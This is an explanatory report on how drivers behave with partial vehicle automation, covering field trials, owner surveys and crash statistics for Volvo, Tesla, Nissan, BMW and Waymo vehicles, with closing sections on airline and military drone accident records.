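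Pilots also have more time than drivers to take over, sometimes several minutes according to the psychologist Ben Morrison in Macquarie University's *Vehicle automation can leave drivers “out of the loop” and at risk*. Lu, Happee and de Winter cite research in which visually distracted drivers needed about seven seconds just to regain situation awareness. In a sudden takeover, after-effects may therefore do more harm than any loss of skill. But a small loss of skill is also more dangerous for a driver than for a pilot who has minutes to respond.

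## How drivers behave with partial automation on real roads

Researchers study what drivers do with partial automation on ordinary trips by lending them cars with cameras inside or collecting recordings from their own cars. The car's data or a view of the dashboard shows when the automation is on. Trained coders watch the video and mark when the driver holds a phone, eats, looks away from the road or lets go of the wheel. The researchers then calculate the share of time drivers spend on each activity with and without automation.

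People coding video of drivers may look harder for distraction if they know the automation is on. To prevent this, Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023), in *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, covered the dashboard indicator with painter's tape until the coders had marked everything else. They also had more than one person code over half of the videos. Darkness and sunglasses can hide a driver's eyes, which is harder to fix. In their month-long trial of new Tesla users, Mueller and colleagues had no usable record of glances for about a third of the car's attention reminders.

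### Volvo drivers over four weeks

IIHS and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) lent Volvo S90s to ten volunteers in the Boston area for four weeks. The car has adaptive cruise control and a Level 2 system called Pilot Assist, which adds lane centring. Drivers are supposed to keep hold of the wheel while using Pilot Assist. *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) counted drivers as disengaged when they were handling electronics or had both hands off the wheel.

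After a month with Pilot Assist, the ten S90 drivers were more than 3 times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the beginning, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. These figures come from the correction to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020). After announcing the original results, IIHS found errors in how the video had been coded, and the team recoded all the S90 video.

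The second figure seems to describe a different comparison. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) analysed the same ten drivers again, together with 19 others. It found that in the last two weeks, the odds of having both hands off the wheel were 17.4 times as high with Pilot Assist as when driving manually (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 88). The odds with Pilot Assist were also 9.55 times as high in the last two weeks as in the first two weeks of its use. Both increases are large, but they come from very little driving. In the last two weeks, the usable video showed the ten drivers using Pilot Assist for about one hour in total, with both hands off the wheel for 6.2% of that time, or less than four minutes.

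The 29 drivers in *Rinse and repeat* took part in three groups between 2016 and 2019. The table shows the share of driving time they spent on visual-manual tasks, such as using a phone or the car's screen, eating and grooming. It covers only driving above 25 mph on motorways and similar roads.

| Group and weeks | Hours with Pilot Assist | Visual-manual tasks with Pilot Assist | Visual-manual tasks driving by hand | Both hands off with Pilot Assist |
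|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, weeks 1–2 | 1.6 | 5.7% | 12.1% | 0.5% |
| A, weeks 3–4 | 1.0 | 18.8% | 16.8% | 6.2% |
| B, weeks 1–2 | 2.4 | 7.4% | 12.8% | 0.1% |
| B, weeks 3–4 | 0.6 | 24.7% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| C, weeks 1–2 | 18.0 | 31.8% | 15.2% | 1.5% |
| C, weeks 3–4 | 7.9 | 33.7% | 18.7% | 2.0% |

Group A is the original ten drivers. Their visual-manual activity with Pilot Assist on more than tripled, but from an unusually low level. In the first two weeks they did less of it with the automation on than when driving by hand, presumably because they were still wary of the system. By the end they did about as much in either mode, with no statistically significant difference. Their activity when driving by hand also rose significantly over the study, so part of the change may have come from getting used to a borrowed car and its cameras.

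Drivers in Group B, by contrast, almost never let go of the wheel, and they used electronics less over time. But the share of their time with Pilot Assist that they spent eating, drinking or grooming rose from 1.1% to 24.0%. The second figure comes from about 36 minutes of driving by ten people, so a few long meals could account for much of it.

Group C used Pilot Assist for about 26 hours, more than four times as long as the other two groups combined. From the start, its drivers did other things about a third of the time they used the system, twice as often as when they drove by hand. Reagan and colleagues could not say why. They had recruited group C under different rules, which may have brought in people who drove more on motorways. Volvo had also changed the software twice by then, making the steering work more continuously and the hands-on warnings more insistent. In training, groups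 A and B had heard mainly about the system's limits, while group C heard about its benefits and watched a researcher use it. The published version of the study, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, suggests that drivers who spend a lot of time on roads where the system works well may relax sooner.

The coders recorded what drivers did with their hands, not where they looked, so "less attention to the road" is partly an inference in all three groups. Group C spent 14.4% of all driving time on electronics, including 9.0% holding a phone, and someone holding a phone may still be watching the road. Drivers in the group actively manipulated a phone for less than 1% of their time with Pilot Assist. Letting go of the wheel is also a doubtful sign of danger. On Volvo's test track, requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not measurably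 change how they responded to an obstacle, and Reagan and colleagues call the safety relevance of hands-free driving unknown.

Adaptive cruise control alone had weaker and less consistent effects. Group A was about as disengaged with it as when driving by hand, or less so. However, *Rinse and repeat* cites studies that found drivers did more side activities with the system on, including Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues' *Behavior change over time when driving with adaptive cruise control* (2022), a trial with ten other volunteers. Lane centring may matter more because it frees the hands as well as the feet.

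### Fourteen new Tesla drivers

The trial by Mueller and colleagues covers more driving with the automation on, 12,161 miles using Tesla's Autopilot. The car checked whether the driver was turning the wheel slightly. If not, it showed a visual reminder, then played sounds, and finally slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

The first, silent reminder rose from an estimated 262 per 1,000 miles in the first week to 331 in the fourth, while reminders that went on to sounds fell from 4.2 to 1.5 per 1,000 miles. In the seconds around a silent reminder, drivers had both hands off the wheel for 33 percentage points more of the time in the fourth week than in the first. They also spent more time looking away and doing other things. The drivers had apparently learned how long they could ignore the silent reminder before the sounds began.

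Drivers had at least one hand on the wheel before 52% of the silent reminders but weren't turning it enough for the sensor, so a reminder does not prove inattention. Answering one does not prove attention either, because on 126 occasions the driver stopped the alert with a knee or another part of the body. The most severe misuse came from very few people. The car locked drivers out 16 times, and 12 of those lockouts involved the same person.

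### Studies with milder results

Drivers in these trials chose when to switch the automation on, so they may have used it mainly on quiet roads, where they would eat or answer messages anyway. To address this, Cooper and his team told participants not to use the automation on one day a week, chosen at random. Their 30 drivers, the same as in the AAA Foundation's study, commuted on motorways around Salt Lake City for six to eight weeks in cars from Tesla, Cadillac, Volvo and Nissan.

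Participants used the automation more than 70% of the time, and less when traffic, weather or roadworks made driving harder. They showed more signs of fatigue with the automation on than when they had chosen to drive by hand, but no more than on days when the researchers had told them to drive by hand. The same was true of fidgeting. Cooper and colleagues concluded that people switched the automation on in situations that were already dull, so the automation itself may not have caused the fatigue.

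This comparison is still slightly uneven because the stretches with automation were mostly easy, while the days without it also included hard ones. If easy roads make people drowsy, this should have made automation look worse, so it is somewhat reassuring that the study found no difference. But with 30 drivers, the study could have missed a modest effect.

The only side activity that increased with automation was listening to the radio. The apparent conflict with the Volvo results comes partly from differing definitions. Cooper and colleagues classed eating, drinking and reaching for things as fidgeting, so the behaviour that rose sharply in group B would not have counted as a secondary task in their study. Fidgeting rose over the weeks, but the rise did not differ significantly between automated and manual driving. In *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior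 Under Partial Vehicle Automation*, Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023) report a similar pattern for secondary tasks and suggest that people were simply becoming comfortable multitasking in these particular cars. Group A's manual driving also fits this explanation.

The AAA Foundation study also found signs that drivers relaxed. The cars' warnings became more frequent over the weeks, as they did in the Tesla trial. In separate test drives, researchers measured participants' mental workload from their responses to signals. At first, workload was higher with automation than without, which Strayer and colleagues suggest may mean that participants were paying more attention to the road. After several weeks of use, it had fallen, but only on the less demanding road.

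The US Federal Highway Administration's *Driver Adaptation to Vehicle Automation* (2022) found more favourable results, though in a simulator. Each of 48 people drove four times over about two weeks. One group had a form of adaptive cruise control, another had lane keeping assistance, a third had both and a fourth had neither. From the second session on, people with cruise control tended to spend more time looking through the windscreen than people driving without help, apparently because they no longer had to check their speed.

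In the first and last sessions, a deer ran across the road or a barrel rolled into it. Drivers with cruise control, alone or combined with lane keeping assistance, responded no worse than drivers without assistance. Those with lane keeping assistance alone were less likely to brake than the other groups, and more of them crashed in the last session than in the first. In the other groups, crashes became slightly less common with practice, but not significantly. In the last session, nine of the 12 drivers without assistance crashed, as did nine with cruise control, 11 with lane keeping assistance and eight with both. More than 80% of drivers crashed in each event, so the events were a poor test of who was better prepared. The systems were also simpler than Pilot Assist or Autopilot. The lane keeping assistance vibrated the seat near the edge of the lane and steered only once the car crossed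 the line, so even drivers with both systems had to keep steering.

The same report cites an earlier experiment on a real road in which people were more alert, and their minds wandered somewhat less, with automation than when they drove the route by hand. Its explanation is that people may test an unfamiliar system's limits in a simulator but treat it cautiously on a real road. Groups A and B were also cautious in their first two weeks, so a single drive could easily miss how drivers behave later.

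### When drivers step in unasked

In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 cases in which drivers took over from the automation. The 364 drivers had cars equipped with openpilot, a driver assistance system that either drove the car or only recorded the trip. In about two-thirds of the recordings, the manufacturer's own automation was driving. The researchers excluded takeovers that involved turns, lane changes or stops at lights, which left 6,206 in which the driver was keeping to the lane or following another vehicle.

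When drivers took over by braking or steering, they started before the automation switched off in 65.6% of cases. This doesn't show much foresight, because the median lead was 0.08 seconds and pressing the brake is often what switches the automation off.

In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. Researchers measure the urgency of such a situation by the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. In 78.5% of these cases, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. An estimated half of the conflicts were over within about 2.1 seconds, and three-quarters within five.

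Time to collision can fall even when the driver brakes soon enough and hard enough to avoid a crash. It starts to rise only when the closing speed, *c*, is dropping at a rate greater than *c*²/*s*, where *s* is the gap between the vehicles. Suppose the gap is 40 metres and the car is closing at 10 metres per second, so the time to collision is 4 seconds. If the driver brakes so that the closing speed falls by 2 m/s every second, the cars stop converging after 5 seconds, 15 metres apart. The time to collision still falls slightly for about the first second, because 2 m/s² is less than 10²/40, or 2.5 m/s².

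Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 takeovers with signs of danger, and in 323 of them the car was rapidly closing on a vehicle in its path. In 40% of those, the time to collision dropped below two seconds after the takeover. The dataset has video of the road but not of the driver, so we can't tell whether the drivers had been looking away. It also includes only takeovers, so we can't calculate how often drivers failed to step in. Without similar approaches in manual driving to compare, we can't tell whether the same people would have braked earlier when driving manually.

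### What owners believe and say they would do

Surveys can show what drivers think their cars will do, and a mistaken belief can make a driver slower to take over. In an older evaluation of adaptive cruise control by NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, only two participants knew that the system in their own car did not detect stopped vehicles. Participants trusted the system more as they gained experience, but they did not appear to become more complacent.

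IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports an online survey of 1,260 regular users of partial automation. Respondents watched a video of a driver steering gently from one side of the lane to the other, and said how their own car would react. Most thought the automation would stay on and keep helping. The Ford and Nissan systems in the survey do this, but the General Motors and Tesla systems stop centring the car when the driver steers. A driver who makes a small correction in a General Motors or Tesla car may therefore be steering alone without realising it.

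The owners also watched a car overtake a pickup whose trailer was weaving in and out of its lane. Ford and Nissan owners were 48% less likely than General Motors and Tesla owners to say they would carry on hands-free, and 29% more likely to say they would steer to one side. IIHS suggests that drivers hesitate to steer if doing so switches the system off. But people who buy a Tesla may differ from people who buy a Nissan, and the survey recorded only what owners said they would do.

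### From looking away to crashing

These studies suggest that many drivers do more non-driving tasks with partial automation than when driving manually, at least once they are used to the system. They don't show that those drivers crash more. Research has repeatedly linked visual-manual distraction to crashes in manual driving, but looking away is less dangerous when the car keeps its lane and distance. Reagan and colleagues say that, all else being equal, doing another task should be safer with this support than without it, though nobody has demonstrated this.

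Drivers also choose when to look away, so they can be distracted more often and still meet fewer hazards while distracted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driver meets a hazard once every 5,000 miles on average, or 20 times in 100,000 miles. When driving by hand, the driver spends 15% of the distance on other tasks, whatever the traffic, and so is distracted for three of the 20 hazards. With automation, the driver is distracted for 30% of the distance, but only on quiet stretches where hazards are a quarter as common as average, so the number falls to 1.5. It would be six if the driver ignored the traffic when choosing when to look away. The drivers around Salt Lake City did use automation less when conditions were harder, so some selection of this kind is plausible.

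Looking away only at quiet moments doesn't remove the risk, because drivers can't predict hazards such as a tyre in the road or a stopped car hidden behind a lorry. The automation may also fail to handle these hazards. The longer a driver looks away, the more likely a hazard is to appear unseen. The total time spent looking away therefore matters less than how long each glance lasts and how often it coincides with a hazard the car misses.

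To measure that, researchers would need to record the driver's eyes, the road ahead and the state of the automation at the same time, both before crashes and during uneventful driving at similar places and speeds. They could then compare how often drivers looked away in each case. They would also need to randomly assign days with and without automation, as Cooper and colleagues did, and compare all the driving on the two kinds of day. Otherwise the results would again depend on when drivers choose to turn the automation on.

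The main obstacle to measuring how partial automation affects crash rates is the amount of driving needed. The miles analysed in the Volvo and Tesla trials total about 21,000. Endsley cited a rate of one crash per 491,641 miles for human drivers, which would mean about 0.04 crashes over that distance. To have a good chance of detecting a doubling of the crash rate, a study would need roughly 12 million miles with automation and the same number without it. Detecting a 20% increase would take over 200 million miles of each. Near-crashes are more frequent, so a study of them would need fewer miles. But researchers would first have to show that near-crashes predict real crashes equally well whether the person or the car was driving.

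## Crash and insurance statistics for automated vehicles

Researchers have used police and insurance records to study drivers with crash avoidance systems, drivers who supervise partial automation, and vehicles with no driver at all. No single study compares all three, and the studies use different baselines, so their percentages can't be reliably ranked against one another.

### Drivers with crash avoidance

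The largest set of estimates comes from PARTS, a partnership between car manufacturers and the US government. Its *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) matched equipment data for 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023 with police crash reports from 16 states.

The analysts had no mileage for these vehicles, so they used quasi-induced exposure, which estimates how much a car is on the road from how often other vehicles hit it from behind. This assumes that the car's own emergency braking doesn't affect how often it is hit from behind. Suppose cars without emergency braking run into the vehicle ahead 100 times for every 100 times they are hit from behind, and cars with it do so 51 times per 100. The ratio is 0.51, so the estimated reduction in these crashes is 49%. The table shows the actual estimates, with 95% confidence intervals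 in brackets.

| System and type of crash | All crashes | Moderate or worse injury | Fatal or serious injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic emergency braking: hitting the vehicle ahead | 49.1% fewer (48.5 to 49.7) | 55.3% fewer (53.8 to 56.8) | 41.8% fewer (36.2 to 46.9) |
| Pedestrian emergency braking: hitting pedestrians or cyclists | 8.5% fewer (3.6 to 13.2), injury crashes only | 7.9% fewer (2.1 to 13.3) | 10.0% fewer (1.5 to 17.8) |
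| Lane departure warning and lane keeping assistance: leaving the road | 5.3% fewer (3.1 to 7.4) | 9.2% fewer (5.1 to 13.2) | Not significant |
| The same two systems plus lane centring: leaving the road | 4.4% fewer (1.3 to 7.4) | 10.6% fewer (4.9 to 15.9) | 12% fewer (0.9 to 21.2) |

Emergency braking has also improved. The estimated reduction in all crashes with the vehicle ahead was 45.5% for model years 2015–2017 and 51.6% for 2021–2023. The effect on pedestrian crashes is less certain. Mueller's *Advanced driver assistance* cites an earlier IIHS study that found 27% fewer pedestrian crashes, about three times the PARTS figure, and notes that these systems can perform poorly in the dark.

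The PARTS data record whether a car had a system, but not whether it was switched on. This matters little for emergency braking, since Mueller reports that it was on in 93% of the cars researchers checked at dealerships in 2023. A bigger concern is that hard automatic braking might cause the driver behind to hit the car. The method would count those extra collisions as a sign of more driving, which would exaggerate the benefit.

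The 49% figure already accounts for any extra rear-end crashes caused by drivers following more closely or paying less attention because their car can brake by itself. Drivers may have become somewhat more careless, but not enough to cancel out the benefit.

### Drivers who supervise partial automation

In the PARTS results, cars with lane centring left the road about as often as cars with only lane departure warning and lane keeping assistance. But the analysis covered all kinds of road, while drivers use lane centring mostly on motorways. Studies of BMW and Nissan cars by the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI) in 2021 and by IIHS in 2024 come closer to isolating the effect of partial automation.

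HLDI found that Nissan Rogues with forward collision warning and emergency braking had 8% fewer insurance claims for damage to other people's property than Rogues without them. Adaptive cruise control and ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's partial automation system, brought no further reduction. BMW and Mini cars with collision warning and emergency braking had 13% fewer such claims, and those that also had adaptive cruise control had 25% fewer. BMW's Driving Assistant Plus, which adds lane centring, brought no significant further improvement.

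The 25% figure may reflect better emergency braking rather than adaptive cruise control, because BMW fitted those cars with both. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, explains that on some models the basic emergency braking worked only up to 35 mph, while the version sold with adaptive cruise control worked at all speeds.

Claims records omit the type of road and include many minor bumps in car parks, which could hide a benefit on motorways. Cicchino therefore used police reports from 17 states between 2013 and 2022. She counted rear-end crashes in which the study car hit the vehicle ahead, and lane departure crashes in which it ran off the road or sideswiped a vehicle going the same way. She took mileage from odometer readings and adjusted for state, model year, and the driver's age and sex.

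Emergency braking with collision warning cut the Rogue's rear-end crashes on motorways by 49%. This matches the PARTS estimate, even though Cicchino used mileage instead of quasi-induced exposure. Her margin of error is much wider (29% to 64%). The next table compares cars with partial automation and cars with only the matching crash avoidance systems. A rate ratio of 0.74 means 26% fewer crashes per mile.

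| Comparison | Rate ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue, rear-end crashes on motorways | 0.74 | 0.55 to 1.00 |
| Rogue, rear-end crashes where the limit is 35 mph or less | 0.57 | 0.41 to 0.80 |
| Rogue, lane departures on motorways | 0.75 | 0.56 to 1.00 |
| Rogue, lane departures where the limit is 35 mph or less | 0.69 | 0.51 to 0.93 |
| BMW and Mini, lane departures on motorways | 0.89 | 0.68 to 1.17 |

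Cicchino concluded that the cars with partial automation probably had lower crash rates because of something else about them or their owners. On motorways, the rate of these crashes was about a quarter lower for Rogues with the system, but the difference was at least as large on slow roads, where drivers seldom use it and its lane centring works only behind another vehicle.

Headlights are one possible explanation, because the difference in lane departures was largest in the dark. IIHS notes that Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have headlights rated acceptable, which reduce single-vehicle crashes at night by about 15% compared with those rated poor. Better headlights are a less convincing explanation for the rear-end crashes, since a driver can see the tail lights ahead. People who paid extra for the system may have been more careful drivers.

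The comparison with slow roads has a weakness that Cicchino partly acknowledges. Her mileage figures combined all types of road. If owners with partial automation did a larger share of their driving on motorways than other owners, they would have fewer slow-road crashes per total mile driven, even if the system did nothing. Their motorway crash rate would also look too high, which could hide a real benefit.

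Drivers also use these systems too little for this kind of study to detect a moderate effect. Cicchino cites a study in which Volvo drivers had Pilot Assist on for an average of 8% to 20% of their motorway miles, depending on the version. In another, Super Cruise had never been used in 28% of the General Motors cars equipped with it. If a system halved crashes while it was on, and drivers used it for 20% of their motorway miles, total motorway crashes would fall by only 10%. If it instead increased crashes by half while it was on, the total would rise by 10%. The BMW results are compatible with anything from 32% fewer crashes to 17% more, so they can't rule out either effect.

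The BMWs dated from 2013 to 2017 and the Rogues from 2017 to 2019, and neither company still sells the same system. The PARTS results include cars up to model year 2023, and the effect of lane systems did not change significantly between older and newer models. Cicchino also cites a 2022 study of General Motors cars that found no meaningful difference in motorway crash risk between cars with and without Super Cruise. The NTSB reviewed the evidence in 2026 and still considered the safety benefit of partial automation questionable.

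Even a perfect system would have a limited effect on total crashes if people used it only on motorways. Cicchino reports that 6% of US police-reported crashes in 2021 were rear-end crashes or unintentional lane departures on interstates.

### Tesla's crash rates and the mix of roads

Tesla can tell whether Autopilot was on, which IIHS and HLDI could not do. The company publishes crash rates for driving with Autopilot and for driving with only its active safety systems, and the Autopilot rate is lower. The baseline is sensible because drivers not using Autopilot still have crash avoidance. But drivers use Autopilot mostly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile.

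An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose cars have 0.5 crashes per million miles on motorways and 2 in towns, and that a driver assistance system has no effect on either rate. If 90% of the miles with the system on are on motorways, its crash rate is

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.65 per million miles.

If only 30% of manual driving is on motorways, the manual rate is

0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 2 = 1.55 per million miles.

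A system that does nothing appears to prevent 58% of crashes. Even a system that increased crashes by half on both kinds of road would have a rate of 0.975, which is 37% below the manual rate. A system would have to make crashes about 2.4 times as common before its rate matched the manual rate.

The difference between roads in this example is fairly close to the real one. According to Cicchino, interstates accounted for 26% of the miles driven in the US in 2021 but 10% of the crashes. Other roads therefore had about three times as many crashes per mile as interstates, compared with four times in the example.

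Cicchino describes a 2024 analysis in which Noah Goodall adjusted Tesla's figures for the amount of motorway driving. After the adjustment, the crash rates with and without Autopilot were closer than Tesla had reported. But driving conditions can also differ on the same type of road. The drivers around Salt Lake City used automation less in bad weather, heavy traffic and roadworks. If Tesla drivers do the same, motorway miles driven with Autopilot are still easier than those driven without it.

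Another difficulty is how to classify crashes that happen just after the driver takes over from Autopilot. Counting them as manual driving would hide the failures that a supervising driver is there to handle, but if every crash within a certain time after Autopilot switches off were attributed to Autopilot, the count would include some that it did not cause.

An outside researcher cannot tell from Tesla's published crash rates whether Autopilot makes drivers safer. That would require knowing the road, weather, traffic and time of day for each trip, with and without Autopilot, and the rule for assigning crashes to each group.

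### What the US incident reports leave out

The US database of Level 2 crashes may not offer an independent check. Tesla filed 2,439 reports between July 2021 and December 2025, about 85% of the total. According to the NTSB, the next two manufacturers filed 99 and 60, and nine filed fewer than ten each.

The difference seems to be mainly due to how companies learn about crashes. About 83% of Tesla's reports came from telematics, which is data the car transmits automatically. Ford's cars also transmit data, but not whether an airbag has inflated. Ford learned of one fatal crash from an internet forum nearly two weeks later, and of another when the NTSB asked about it. The low crash counts from manufacturers other than Tesla are implausible given how common their systems are. Among 2023 models from nine of these manufacturers, 54% had lane centring.

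Automatic reporting may not explain the whole difference. If all telematics reports are excluded, Tesla still accounts for about 415 of the roughly 745 remaining reports, a little over half. Tesla drivers may use partial automation for more miles than other drivers do, or they may crash more often while using it. The database contains no mileage data, so it can't show which explanation is correct.

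The database doesn't show cause either. It includes any crash in which the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before, even if the driver had taken over or another vehicle was at fault. Crashes that drivers prevent aren't reported, so the database doesn't measure how often supervision works. The reports are useful for finding defects and choosing crashes to investigate, but ranking manufacturers by number of reports would penalise the company that detects its crashes best.

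### Waymo's vehicles without a driver

Waymo publishes the miles its taxis travel without a driver, so researchers can calculate a crash rate. In 2025, the company's researchers published a peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers covering 56.7 million miles. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a newer comparison from outside the company, covers about 50 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024. It is a preprint that IIHS has submitted to a journal, and it relies on Waymo for the mileage.

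Companies had to report even trivial contacts with driverless vehicles, while human drivers often don't report small crashes to the police. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. Two of the three reviewers had to agree, and they discussed any case where no two did. They counted uncertain cases as reportable, which worked against Waymo.

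The final comparison included 64 driverless Waymo crashes, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. Both figures exclude motorways, where Waymo did not yet run without a driver.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Rate compared with human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
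| Hits the vehicle ahead (two vehicles) | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.37 |
| Another vehicle hits it from behind (two vehicles) | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35 to 1.03 |
| Collision from the side or at an angle | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26 to 0.59 |
| Single vehicle | 4 | 0.15 | 0.06 to 0.40 |
| Involves a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03 to 1.69 |
| Involves a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |
| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11 to 0.32 |

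Overall, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. Its vehicles very rarely hit the vehicle ahead, and there is no sign that cautious or sudden braking led other drivers to hit them more often. For pedestrians and cyclists, the numbers are too small to tell whether Waymo does better or worse than people.

The result depends heavily on which minor crashes the researchers count. Waymo's driverless vehicles had 372 reported crashes on public roads. Counting all of them would give 7.4 per million miles, nearly twice the human rate, but that comparison would be unfair to Waymo because people don't report over half of their crashes. However, Teoh and colleagues found that the police were involved in 16% of the incidents they had judged too minor to report. If the same share of Waymo's 308 excluded crashes should have been counted, its rate would still be about 44% lower than the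 human rate. The police were also absent from many crashes that the researchers did count, so the true difference could also be larger than 68%.

As with Tesla's figures, the mix of places could distort the comparison. More than half of Waymo's miles were in Phoenix, where human drivers have a relatively high crash rate. Weighting the human rates by the share of Waymo's miles in each city gives a difference of 67%, so the mix of cities hardly affects the result. The streets within each city are harder to compare. For San Francisco, the human figures include Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo drove mainly in the city itself. Waymo's crash rate was 35% lower than the human rate in San Francisco and 76% lower in Phoenix. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that is based on only two crashes.

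Waymo's lower injury rate is partly due to empty vehicles. Nearly half of its 64 crashes happened with nobody on board, so fewer people could be hurt. If all the vehicles had carried passengers, and people had been hurt as often as in the occupied ones, Waymo's rate would still be about two-thirds lower than that of human drivers, even with every crash of unknown severity counted as an injury crash for both. Waymo had no fatal crashes in 50 million miles, but human drivers would have had only about 1.1 on average over that distance, so this is weak evidence about deaths.

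The human average includes drunk, distracted and speeding drivers. In Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), Teoh says Waymo's vehicles don't get distracted or drunk and, as far as IIHS knows, don't speed. A sober, attentive driver might compare much better with Waymo than the average driver does.

The average also includes many older cars without emergency braking, so it is a lower standard than a driver with crash avoidance. Emergency braking prevents about half of the crashes in which a car hits the one ahead. Waymo had 91% fewer rear-end crashes, and the lower end of the confidence interval is 63%. By this rough comparison, Waymo's advantage in rear-end crashes is probably larger than emergency braking alone would give.

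These results apply to Waymo as it operated at the time. Other driverless companies publish little or no mileage, so Teoh and colleagues could not calculate crash rates for them. One of these companies, Cruise, had 41 driverless crashes serious enough to count before it stopped operating without drivers in October 2023. A company with a poor record has less reason to publish its mileage.

These vehicles had nobody on board ready to take over, though remote staff could send them guidance. Their crash rate therefore reflects how well the machine drives, and the results are evidence about the effect of removing the driver. They don't show that a person can supervise a less capable machine, or that a Level 2 car would be safer with nobody watching it.

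A comparison of the same Waymo vehicles with and without a safety driver would come closer to measuring the effect of supervision. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* mentions that 25 of Waymo's 89 reportable crashes happened under supervision. But Waymo does not publish its supervised miles, so nobody outside the company can calculate a supervised crash rate. Safety drivers may also work mainly in new areas or with new software, where more crashes would be likely anyway.

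### Airline accidents since the 1950s

Airlines kept their pilots while automating the cockpit, so their safety record reflects people and automation working together. Shift Magazine (2021) cites figures from Missy Cummings, who directed a laboratory on humans and automation at Duke University. Accidents in US commercial jet operations fell from about 4 per million departures in 1959 to 1.4 in 2012, a drop of 65%. The magazine says automation "undoubtedly played a role".

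Automation likely played a role, but the trend can't show how large it was. Over the same half-century, engines became more reliable, radar and weather forecasting improved, and airlines changed how they trained crews. New aircraft often combined several of these improvements with more automation, so comparing older and newer aircraft doesn't isolate the effect of automation either. Airlines never randomly assigned similar aircraft to fly with and without automation.

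The overall accident rate could also fall while a new kind of accident became more common. This would happen if automation prevented many navigation errors but caused a smaller number of accidents by confusing pilots.

Estimating automation's share requires knowing what the accident rate would have been without it. If the other improvements alone would have reduced the rate from 4 to 2 per million departures, automation would account for the further fall to 1.4. If they would have reduced it to 1.2, automation would have made flying slightly more dangerous. The published accident rate would be 1.4 in both cases.

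## Drones and robots: accident records and operator studies

Airlines automated their cockpits while much else about flying changed, so their accident rate can't isolate the effect of automation. Military drones allow a more direct comparison, because by 2004 the US armed forces had some models that people landed by hand and others that landed themselves. Because drones carry nobody, their accident records mostly count damaged aircraft. The US Army's most serious accident class includes any accident that destroys an aircraft, even if it hurts nobody. Records for factory and warehouse robots instead count injuries to the people who work near them.

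### Crew errors and machine failures

*A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* (Williams, 2004), written for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), sorts military drone accidents by cause. Its "human factors" category covers crew mistakes and problems with alarms, displays and procedures, but not mistakes by maintenance staff. An accident can fall into more than one category.

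| Drone | How it lands | Accidents | Human factors | Mechanical or electrical failure | Landing errors or landing-system failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter (Army) | By hand, pilot beside the runway | 32 | 15 (47%) | 16 (50%) | 7 (22%) |
| Pioneer (Navy) | By hand, pilot in sight of the aircraft | 239 | 68 (28%) | 156 (65%) | 46 (19%) |
| Predator (Air Force) | By hand, through a camera | 12 | 8 (67%) | 5 (42%) | 1 (8%) |
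| Shadow (Army) | Automatically | 24 | 5 (21%) | 10 (42%) | 6 (25%) |

Human error contributes to an estimated 70% to 80% of accidents in crewed aircraft. The shares for drones are lower, but drones also crashed much more often and their parts failed more, so the lower shares don't mean that their crews flew better. Suppose crews cause 10 accidents and mechanical failures cause 5, so crews account for two-thirds. If designers switch to cheaper parts and mechanical failures cause 30, the crews' share falls to a quarter, even though they still cause 10 accidents.

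Estimates of how many drone accidents involve human error vary widely. Aviation Today's *Learning from UAV Mishaps* (2005) cites a Defense Department study that put the share at 17% and an Air Force study that put it at 60.2% of 221 accidents between 1994 and 2003. An Army study that used the same classification scheme as the Air Force found human error in only 32% of 56 accidents. Differences in the mix of aircraft explain part of this variation. Many accident records were also only one sentence long, so the classification depended heavily on the analyst's judgement.

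Individual cases are more useful than the totals because they show how a badly designed control station can turn a small slip into a crash. Predator pilots had to spend about seven seconds going through four menus to switch off the autopilot, and the main display did not show whether the autopilot was on. The key sequence for the lights was almost the same as the one that cut the engine. One pilot accidentally erased the aircraft's onboard memory during a flight.

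Some kinds of crash can happen only to drones. After a Shadow drone was damaged on landing, its crew sent a command to stop the engine, but its broken antenna did not receive it. The same control station then took over a second Shadow that was coming in to land. The command was still in the system, so the second aircraft's engine stopped and it crashed. Williams (2006), in *Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents*, treats such handovers between stations as one of three main flight-control problems, along with confusing controls for pilots on the ground and the automation itself.

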